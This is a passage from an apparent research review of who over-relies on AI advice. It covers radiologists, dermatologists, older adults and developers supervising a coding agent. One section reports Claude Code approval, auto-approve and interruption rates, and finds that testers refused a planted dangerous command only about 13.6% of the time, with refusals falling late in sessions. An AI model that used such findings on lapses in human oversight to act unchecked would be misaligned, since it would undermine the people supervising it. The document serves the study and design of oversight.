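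For comparison, Yu and colleagues also split the radiologists by their actual gains, as a perfect predictor would. The upper half improved by 0.472 points and the lower half got worse by 0.357, a gap of 0.83. The split predicted from the survey facts showed none of this gap, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. If the two predicted groups' estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.45 points either way. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers, concluded in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that "we should not look at radiologists as a uniform population".

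### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

Skill seems a more promising predictor of benefit from AI than years of experience, since a weaker radiologist makes more errors for the AI to correct. But when Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, regression to the mean produced a false link between them. Each extra point of error without AI went with 0.357 points more benefit (p < 0.001). Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

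Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, with a long-run error of 10 points, and AI doesn't affect either one's performance. In a short test without AI, one is lucky and has an error of 8, while the other is unlucky and has an error of 12. In the test with AI, neither is lucky or unlucky, and both have an error of 10. The radiologist who started at 12 appears weak and seems to have improved by 2 points with AI. The one who started at 8 appears strong and seems to have worsened by 2 points. An analyst would conclude that AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones, although both changes came from chance.

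The mistake is to use the same score twice, once as the measure of skill and again as the starting point for measuring benefit. Any luck in that score pushes both in the same direction. In the notation of a regression of benefit on error without AI,

slope = (covariance of true benefit and true error + variance of luck) ÷ (variance of true error + variance of luck)

If benefit has nothing to do with skill, the covariance is zero, but the variance of luck keeps the slope above zero.

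Split sampling solves the problem by measuring skill and benefit on different cases. For each case, Yu and colleagues measured benefit from the radiologist's error without AI on that case, and skill from the radiologist's other cases without AI. A lucky reading could no longer affect both measures, and the link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant. Luck also makes the measure of skill noisy, which makes any real link look weaker, but Yu and colleagues had corrected for that. Radiologists who did well alone still tended to do well with AI, so the AI had not evened out their abilities.

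Any evaluator who gives users a pre-test, selects the lowest scorers and reports how much they improved with AI faces the same problem. Grouping users by years of experience avoids it, because luck on the pre-test doesn't affect which group they are in.

### Accuracy and confidence together

A newer analysis of the same experiment again gives some support for skill as a predictor of who benefits from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used all 227 available radiologists and converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers. On this measure, accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Martin also measured calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Someone who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on different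 cases from those used to measure the benefit of AI.

Neither accuracy nor calibration alone clearly predicted who gained from AI (p = 0.052 and 0.96, respectively), but both did when considered together. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more, about the size of the average gain from the AI.

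This is probably because the two traits have opposite effects but are correlated, at about 0.7 as implied by Martin's coefficients. Accurate radiologists have fewer errors to correct, but they also tend to know better when they might be wrong, so comparing them with inaccurate radiologists combines both effects.

This finding is tentative. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and neither trait was a significant predictor in a subset of 140 radiologists that approximates Yu and colleagues' sample. The link with calibration also weakened under some alternative measures. If the finding holds, evaluators who want to apply it would have to test people without AI, because neither accuracy nor calibration can be inferred from a job title.

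### Inexperienced readers and wrong advice

The best-known evidence that experience does matter comes from mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI and rate each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

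Wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy in every group, but much less among the most experienced. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Only five people were in the very experienced group, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how often each group would have been right alone. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard for beginners anyway.

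A later experiment with a language model found an even sharper contrast. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases and the estimates of cancer risk, and two radiologists checked them and decided the correct answers. Each resident saw some cases with a suitable estimate and others with a deliberately wrong one.

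The ten early-stage residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was suitable and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the AI's estimate for a cancer was too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Across all cases, the ten advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with suitable estimates to 89.3% with wrong ones. They also recognised the errors, giving wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

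All the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast radiology, so "advanced" meant specific training in this task as well as more years in medicine. This may be why the label worked so well here. The radiologists Yu and colleagues studied differed mainly in how long they had practised, and a split at six years is a weak indicator of who reads chest X-rays well.

### Net benefit and response to errors

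Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of an AI that was usually close to the specialists, whereas Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the AI's advice was wrong. If the AI is rarely wrong, even a large difference in how radiologists respond to its errors can have almost no effect on the net result. The table applies the accuracy rates from the mammogram experiment to an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, as in the main test, and to one that is wrong 5% of the time.

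| Readers | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Overall, AI wrong 30% of the time | Overall, AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

The least and most experienced readers differ by about 26 points when the AI's suggestion is wrong, but would differ by less than 4 points overall if the AI were wrong 5% of the time. The overall figure assumes that readers would respond to rare errors as they did to common ones. They might check even less if the AI rarely failed.

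The chest X-ray experiment also provides evidence that bad advice does harm. The AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.68 points on average when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists', but increased their error by 16.8 points when the gap was more than 80 points. Gaps that large were so rare that they barely affected the average. These figures combine all the radiologists, so they don't show whether bad advice harmed the less experienced ones more.

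Inexperienced radiologists can also gain more from correct advice, which offsets the harm from wrong advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. The three inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, or 11 more detections out of a possible 36. But they also became much less willing to dismiss the AI's false alarms. They rated these places as certainly free of aneurysms 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times with it, and their recommendations for follow-up scans of these places rose from 9 to 21.

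The three very experienced readers dismissed the false alarms 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI, and their detection rate hardly changed (94% alone and 97% with AI). A single accuracy score would hide much of this difference, because it would count the juniors' extra false alarms against their extra detections. In ordinary screening, extra false alarms would also be more common relative to extra detections, since only about 2% of people have an aneurysm.

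Kim and colleagues tested false alarms, but an AI can also mislead radiologists by missing a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at these cases. An evaluator who tests only false alarms could therefore miss this possibly more dangerous form of over-reliance.

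### Experience and trust among dermatologists

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of dermatologists, measured reliance with the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. The study had 223 participants, most of them recruited through the German professional association. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, they rated the lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 19 of the images.

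The dermatologists hardly used the AI. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while always following the AI would have given them 79%. They adopted right advice in 10% of the cases where they needed it (a relative AI reliance of 0.10) and switched to wrong advice in 14% of the cases where their own first answer was right (a relative self-reliance of 0.86). The second rate may be higher because of the scoring. An answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so even a small move towards wrong advice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Measured by how far they moved their ratings, the dermatologists followed right advice slightly more than wrong advice.

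More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. They were less likely to accept correct advice and more likely to resist wrong advice, but the effect was tiny. By reducing trust, each additional year of experience lowered relative AI reliance by about 0.001, or 2 percentage points over 20 years. The benefit from AI did not differ significantly with experience. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest. Like the tutors who resisted good advice, the experienced dermatologists had little to gain from extra caution, because the AI was right more often than they were.

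A general tendency to trust technology had a clearer effect. Dermatologists who were more trusting accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, so the trait predicted how much they relied on the AI but not whether they relied on it appropriately. Liking technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying demanding thought (need for cognition) had no significant effect. Evaluators who recruit enthusiasts and sceptics by asking whether they enjoy using technology might therefore not capture differences in how much they trust it.

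### Seniority in hospitals and newer trials

All these experiments took place outside normal work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied real diagnoses. It covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read in one American hospital system, before and after the hospital system introduced an AI that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not.

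Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's flags in a year, while others rejected none. Part of this variation must be chance. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged roughly one in nine, or about seven a year. A radiologist who rejects 16% of flags in the long run would reject three or more out of seven in about 9% of years by chance.

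Years since medical school did not clearly explain the variation. Agreement with the AI's flags ranged from 80.6% in the most experienced quarter of radiologists to 87.2% among those with six to ten years, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.50). Agreement may still decline with experience. The estimated trend and its p-value imply that 20 more years of experience could be associated with anything from about 10 percentage points less agreement to 2 points more. The number of scans a radiologist had read made no clear difference either.

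How radiologists used the software was more informative. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the AI's alerts to inspect them agreed with 91% of its flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who inspected very few alerts and among those who inspected nearly half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who inspect very few alerts bypass the AI, while those who inspect nearly half check it carefully. The same agreement rate could therefore reflect either neglect or careful checking, and agreement rates don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

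Radiologists' experience with the AI may also matter more than their experience in the profession. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell appropriate reliance from over-reliance because they did not know which patients had clots.

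Recent trials that compare juniors and seniors are mostly small, and their results conflict. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI raised the accuracy of junior pathologists by 12.5 percentage points and of senior ones by 4.4, but only eight pathologists took part. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), experience predicted radiologists' accuracy only when they had AI support, which could mean that the more experienced used it better. But the reported statistics correspond to about 11 radiologists, too few to distinguish the correlation between experience and accuracy without AI (roughly 0.4) from the one with it (roughly 0.6).

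Trials with language models have not settled whether seniority matters. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that the benefit did not differ significantly by seniority among 42 orthopaedic doctors of intermediate and senior rank (p = 0.10). The researchers warn that this is not evidence of equal benefit, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also left out junior doctors, who over-relied most in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments.

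Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Planting errors in three of the six suggestions lowered the doctors' diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

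Grouping by seniority seems most useful when it separates people who have learned the task from those who have not, such as residents before and after a breast rotation. Among people who already do the job, seniority can leave most of the variation unexplained. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals may need to test each radiologist with the AI, on cases like those of their own patients, before deciding who should use it.

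## New and experienced users supervising a coding agent

The radiologists who rejected fewer of the AI's flags after their first year changed as they gained experience with the tool, regardless of their seniority. Far more data on this kind of change exist for coding agents, which are AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands for a user. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who supervise an agent may have to understand changes across many files, monitor long tasks, respond to approval requests and decide when to step in.

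### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default. Users could turn on full auto-approve to let it act without asking, and they could interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, where a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

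The comparison covers all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it measures experience by the number of sessions a person has had. The rates come from smoothed curves and are approximate.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Share of turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

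Experienced users check less but interrupt more. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so seldom needs to interrupt. With auto-approve on, the user has to interrupt to stop the agent mid-task. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed strategy, from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Greater use of auto-approve could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if nearly all interruptions happened with auto-approve on. Suppose sessions have the same number of turns in both modes. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approve doubles from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve on and 1% with it off (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). If the real gap is smaller, something else also raised the rate. Anthropic suggests that experienced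 users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, or may have learned when to intervene.

Longer turns could also raise the rate of interruptions per turn, because they contain more actions that the user might want to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task from the transcript. Each prompt led to about 5 actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. Expertise at a task is different from experience with the agent, but if experienced users' turns contained even 1.8 times as many actions as newcomers' turns, the two groups would interrupt equally often per action.

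Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching a mistake. Of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

### Whether users approve the right actions

Usage logs show which actions users approved but not which ones they should have approved, so logs alone can't measure appropriate reliance. Approval rates are especially uninformative when bad actions are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, refusing every dangerous prompt instead of approving them all would lower a user's approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

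Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous actions by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

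Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The decline within sessions looks like fatigue, but it could also arise because testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Still, the low overall rate fits the argument in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

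If manual review catches about one dangerous command in seven, experienced users who switch it off may not lose much protection. The testers only answered prompts, so it is unknown whether experienced users catch more by watching the agent and interrupting it. Users may also apply their judgement when reviewing plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so an evaluator who counted only responses to permission requests would miss much of their oversight.

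Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. New users on these plans therefore no longer start by approving every step. The February rates predate this change, and a similar comparison today would partly reflect the new default.

### Learning or selection

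Experienced users are also the people who chose to stay. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave and everyone else keeps the same habits, 20 of the remaining 50 auto-approve. The auto-approval rate doubles from 20% to 40%, as it did in Anthropic's data, even though no one has come to trust the agent more.

The study's dates make some selection certain. Anthropic published it 152 days after the earliest sign-up date in the sample, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The start of the curve includes people who tried the product a few times, but only very heavy users reached the far end. Those heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from their first day.

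In Anthropic's study of expertise, when a session ran into trouble, apparent novices abandoned it without any code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Users who abandon a session may still return to the product. But if these novices do stop coming back, the remaining users will be more skilled on average than the newcomers, even if no individual has improved.

To separate learning from selection, Anthropic could look up how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50. The difference between experienced and new users then splits into two parts:

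difference = (stayers' late rate − stayers' early rate) + (stayers' early rate − everyone's early rate)

The difference of 20 percentage points in auto-approve use between new and experienced users can reflect both change within the same people and selection, where people who already used auto-approve more were more likely to stay. If those who stayed had used auto-approve in 35% of their early sessions, only 5 of the 20 points would be change. Anthropic can link sessions in Claude Code, so it could compare the same users' early and later sessions.

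Even if the same users change their behavior over time, the cause could be a better agent rather than practice. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Comparing users who joined in different months but have had the same number of sessions would help separate the effects of practice from those of product improvements. Testing whether practice improves oversight would also require a method such as planting known errors at several points in each user's first months.

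### Knowledge of AI

Months of use might also change how people supervise an agent by teaching them about AI. Two sets of experiments suggest different effects of this knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with middling knowledge of AI switched to its advice most, but neither set shows whether this pattern applies to experienced users.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested whether people can judge their own performance when they use AI. In the first of two studies, 246 Americans recruited through Prolific answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the law-school admission test. They had ChatGPT beside the questions and had to prompt it at least once for each one. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but believed they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and a large sample from earlier research averaged 9.45 without AI.

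In the second study, researchers added a group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment. The 245 people with AI averaged 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while the 207 without it averaged 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, which does not support the idea that AI made people more overconfident.

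Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own AI literacy. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlations were small (0.21 in the first study and 0.20 among AI users in the second). Based on the reported averages and effect sizes, people who were one standard deviation higher in claimed technical understanding overestimated their scores by less than one additional question. In the second study, the confidence of people who claimed more understanding was also a poorer guide to which of their answers were right (r = −0.21), but this link was weaker and not statistically significant in the first study.

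Self-rated literacy is a weak basis for concluding that knowledge makes people overconfident. People who tend to rate themselves highly will probably report both more AI knowledge and higher test scores, and that tendency alone could produce the correlation. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overestimate it.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, avoided this problem by testing people's knowledge of AI, and measured their willingness to use it. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Ratings were 0.05 points lower on average for each additional correct answer, so students who got 20 questions right averaged about 0.3 points lower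 than those who got 14 right.

The same pattern appeared in self-reported use. Among 401 Mechanical Turk workers, those who scored lower on a 17-question test said they had used AI tools more often in the previous six months. Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic, in which people who know less about AI feel more awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. The pattern held even though these people thought AI less capable and feared it more.

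The explanation implies that the pattern should disappear for tasks that seem mechanical. In the last of the seven studies, which had 1,006 participants, the pattern reversed for such tasks. Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI over a human by 0.12 points for tasks that people associate with distinctly human qualities, but raised it by 0.08 points for tasks that rely on abilities AI shares with people. Coding seems closer to the second group, so developers who know more about AI may be more willing to delegate to an agent, although Tully and colleagues did not test this.

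The two papers appear to conflict on AI literacy, which goes with overconfidence in Fernandes and colleagues' data but with restraint in most of Tully and colleagues' studies. Both findings could be true, because a person may use AI selectively and still overrate the results. Much of the conflict may also come from comparing self-ratings with test scores. Neither paper measured how often people followed wrong answers, so neither shows whether knowledge improves reliance. The Mechanical Turk result also suggests that evaluators should not assume frequent users are knowledgeable.

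Teaching people about AI has also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. However, it cites a 2025 paper co-written by Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### The same developers over time

Surveys that compare different people generally find more trust among heavier users. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey of 237 people, those who used AI and agents more reported modestly higher trust but the same level of concern about becoming too reliant. The pattern is similar when people recall their own past. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of the developers surveyed said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they adopted them, and 14.5% said it had fallen.

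*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned developers twice, six months apart, which avoids comparing different people. Of those who answered both times, 77% gave the same rating of AI's effect on their productivity, but the share who said some aspect of their working experience had worsened rose from 14% to 27%. Participants described deciding when to trust the tools as an ongoing task. One would not trust a chatbot's answer enough to "hang my reputation on it" without confirmation from another source.

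These are opinions, and developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. So developers who report growing trust or steady productivity could have become either better or worse at catching an agent's errors.

Practice improves judgement only if people find out when the AI was wrong. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it first. Checking showed them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gave them a weaker and overly favourable impression. When they could see others accepting answers unchecked, which made them more inclined to do the same, a measure of over-reliance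 rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. This result follows from the model's assumptions and involves no human data, but it shows how a workforce could become less careful while gaining months of experience.

### What a one-hour study can measure

A one-hour study of first-time users can show how often newcomers approve a dangerous command, whether they understand the prompts and how quickly their attention fades. These results are relevant to the first weeks of use, but they cannot describe oversight after months, when many people supervise differently. Many experienced users have turned off permission prompts, so a study that shows everyone a series of prompts tests those users on a task they no longer do.

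An hour-long session is also too short for the work in which experienced oversight matters most. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, so a session could fit only one of them. Evaluators can't estimate experienced users' results by adjusting those of newcomers, because no one has shown whether experienced users catch more errors or fewer. To test experienced users, evaluators would need to recruit people who already have months of practice, let them keep their own settings, and count an error as caught whether they refuse the action, interrupt the agent or find the error when they review the finished work.

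## Age, gender and education

Evaluators can record age, gender and education in seconds, but skill at a task and months of practice with a tool are harder to measure. The tutors described earlier, who gave an AI's verdicts less weight than the Prolific participants did, were on average 17 years younger, so age may explain part of that difference. Researchers have studied age and machine advice for more than two decades, partly because they feared that older people would follow faulty devices that manage their health. They have tested gender and education much less.

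### A medication reminder that sometimes failed

Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa published the classic experiment in 2005 under the same title as Ho's doctoral thesis, *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system* (Ho, 2005). Younger and older adults followed a simulated medication schedule while a computer reminded them which drug to take, when and at what dose. The reminders varied in reliability. When the system failed, it gave either no reminder or one with the wrong dose.

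These failures test two kinds of over-reliance. A user makes an omission error by missing a dose because the system gave no reminder, and a commission error by taking the wrong dose because the system recommended it. Ho, Kiff and colleagues (2005) report in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* that older participants made both errors more often than younger ones and trusted the system more. Over-reliance was more common when the system was highly reliable, but it was still frequent when the system was right only 67.5% of the time. Their account doesn't give the size of the age differences.

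How trust changed after failures is less certain. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment as evidence that older users lowered their trust less than younger users when the aid failed. Ho and colleagues mention only that older participants trusted the system more. They also describe an experiment by Sanchez and colleagues in which participants counted objects in a driving video and monitored gauges with the help of an aid. In that experiment, by contrast, older adults' trust ratings changed more than younger adults' did when the aid's reliability fell from 80% to 60%.

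Hensch and colleagues showed 36 people videos of an approaching car with a light signal in its windscreen. Trust fell once the signal began to contradict the car's movements. Older participants rated the signal more positively than younger ones throughout.

Ho's results show more over-reliance among older participants, but not that they should have relied on the system less overall. Someone who would get only half the doses right from memory would get more right by following a 67.5% reliable system, though this may not be safer if a wrong dose is more dangerous than a missed one.

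Ho and colleagues worked at Honeywell, which was developing a monitoring system for older people's homes. They suggested that designers make systems for older users as reliable as possible, because older people over-relied even on fairly unreliable machines. They suggested this despite noting a common fear that near-perfect machines make users complacent.

In Honeywell's 2003 field test in 11 homes, at least one participant also said she did not trust the system. One woman got a reminder for a medicine she had taken half an hour earlier, because she had taken it one minute outside the period the system recognised. The system had worked as designed, but she considered it inaccurate.

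### How memory could lead to over-reliance

Ho and colleagues attribute this mainly to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, which tends to decline with age. To notice a wrong dose in a reminder, a person has to remember the right one and compare the two. Someone who only vaguely remembers their schedule may find a wrong dose as plausible as the right one.

Users could check the reminder against the prescription, but in Ho's model they are already doing two tasks, one of them with the machine's help. Checking adds a third, which can take more effort than the machine saves. A busy person may therefore just follow the reminder, which is usually right.

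Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* that weaker working memory makes it harder for people to combine a machine's past failures into an up-to-date estimate of its reliability. Even people who notice an error may struggle to think of an alternative, because that also requires working memory.

Research by Sanford and Maule, which Ho and colleagues review, fits this account. Participants had to find faults on three machines, which produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. With experience, younger adults began to check the most fault-prone machine more often, but older adults did not.

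If this explanation is right, over-reliance need not come from inattention. Ho's older participants tended to check the system more often than younger ones but made more errors. They may have looked again because they had forgotten what they saw. The explanation also implies that age differences should be largest when people are busy. Two earlier studies that gave people only one or two tasks at once found no age difference in complacency, while Vincenzi and Mouloua found a difference when people had three tasks in a flight simulation. Ho and colleagues conclude that an age difference requires high workload, which is a strong claim to base on so few experiments.

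In a targeting experiment designed to test the role of working memory, however, younger and older adults were about equally complacent, and memory capacity did not predict complacency. The researchers cautioned that the results did not disprove the working-memory explanation.

Older people can also use an aid too little. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 young and 45 older adults search X-ray images of luggage, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid detected 90% of the targets but raised a false alarm on 25% of the images without a target. It improved only the younger participants' ability to tell images with targets from those without, which suggests that the older participants made too little use of its advice, the opposite of what Ho's results would predict.

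### Willingness to use AI, trust in it and following its errors

Claims about older people and AI often conflate whether they want to use it, how much they say they trust it, and whether they follow it when it is wrong. Age can relate differently to each.

Older people are often less willing to use new systems. Rovira and colleagues cite surveys in which 41% of older adults and 21% of younger ones were very concerned about riding in fully self-driving vehicles if no others were available. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) report a similar pattern for chatbots, based on a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, the odds of using them for each of five purposes, from practical tasks to role-play, were 16–26% lower for each extra decade of age.

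Stated trust more often differs in the opposite direction, with older adults reporting more of it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Related Differences in Trust* (Bailey and Leon, 2019) combined 38 data sets on trust in general, not trust in machines. Older adults were more trusting by 0.22 standard deviations (g = 0.22). If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen older adult would be more trusting than a randomly chosen young adult about 56% of the time. The difference was 0.33 when there were signs of untrustworthiness. When the signs were positive, it was 0.15, with no clear age effect. Older people's greater trust may therefore matter most when caution is needed. With neutral signs, older adults reported more trust but did not show more in their behaviour.

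Results for technology vary more. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) found that older adults trusted automation more than students did across consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. But *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna et al., 2026) also lists studies in which younger people trusted voice assistants and chatbots that store personal data more than older people did.

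Rovira and colleagues asked 86 younger and 52 older adults to read eight short stories about self-driving cars and rate their trust in each car from 1 to 7. In one story, the car takes its owner to the library without trouble. In another, it drives through a road closure, hits some cones and parks itself. According to Cohn and colleagues' summary of the results, average trust did not differ by age, but younger adults lowered their trust more than older adults did when the car failed.

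The two groups differed in more than age. Rovira and colleagues recruited the younger group (whose oldest member was 51) through Mechanical Turk and the older group elsewhere. The older volunteers travelled more widely in daily life than the younger ones, the opposite of what earlier research would predict, so they were probably more active than most people their age.

Cohn and colleagues tested trust in a simulated language model among 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77. Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions on cooking, careers, travel, health and medication, and rated the answers. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a voice. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. The voice raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy about equally at all ages, so older people did not seem especially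 susceptible to it.

Enock and Margetts found that older adults were also more likely to trust chatbots on elections, legal matters and health, with 12–14% higher odds for each extra decade of age. If 60% of 25-year-olds trusted chatbots on one of these topics, about 71% of 65-year-olds with the same habits of use would too. The comparison holds regular use constant. Regular users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, and older people use chatbots less, so a raw comparison could have hidden the age difference.

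Neither survey tested whether people act on wrong answers, and trust ratings are a weak substitute for such a test. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak et al., 2012) found that giving a decision aid a human-like design mainly affected younger adults' trust, but changed how much both younger and older adults depended on the aid. A trust questionnaire would largely have missed the effect on older adults.

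The three measures also capture different aspects of risk. Suppose 30 of 100 older people and 70 of 100 younger people ask a chatbot about a medicine, and it gives them all a wrong answer. If 60% of the older users and 40% of the younger users follow it, older users are more vulnerable, but the chatbot misleads more younger people (28) than older people (18). An average for older people can also hide differences among them, for instance if a system works less well for older speakers of African American English.

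### Age and generation

A difference between 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds could come from ageing, or from having grown up in different decades. A single survey cannot separate the two, because anyone's age on the survey date also gives their year of birth. Suppose that trust depends on both:

trust = a × age + g × birth year + constant

Since birth year is the survey year minus age, this becomes

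trust = (a − g) × age + a new constant

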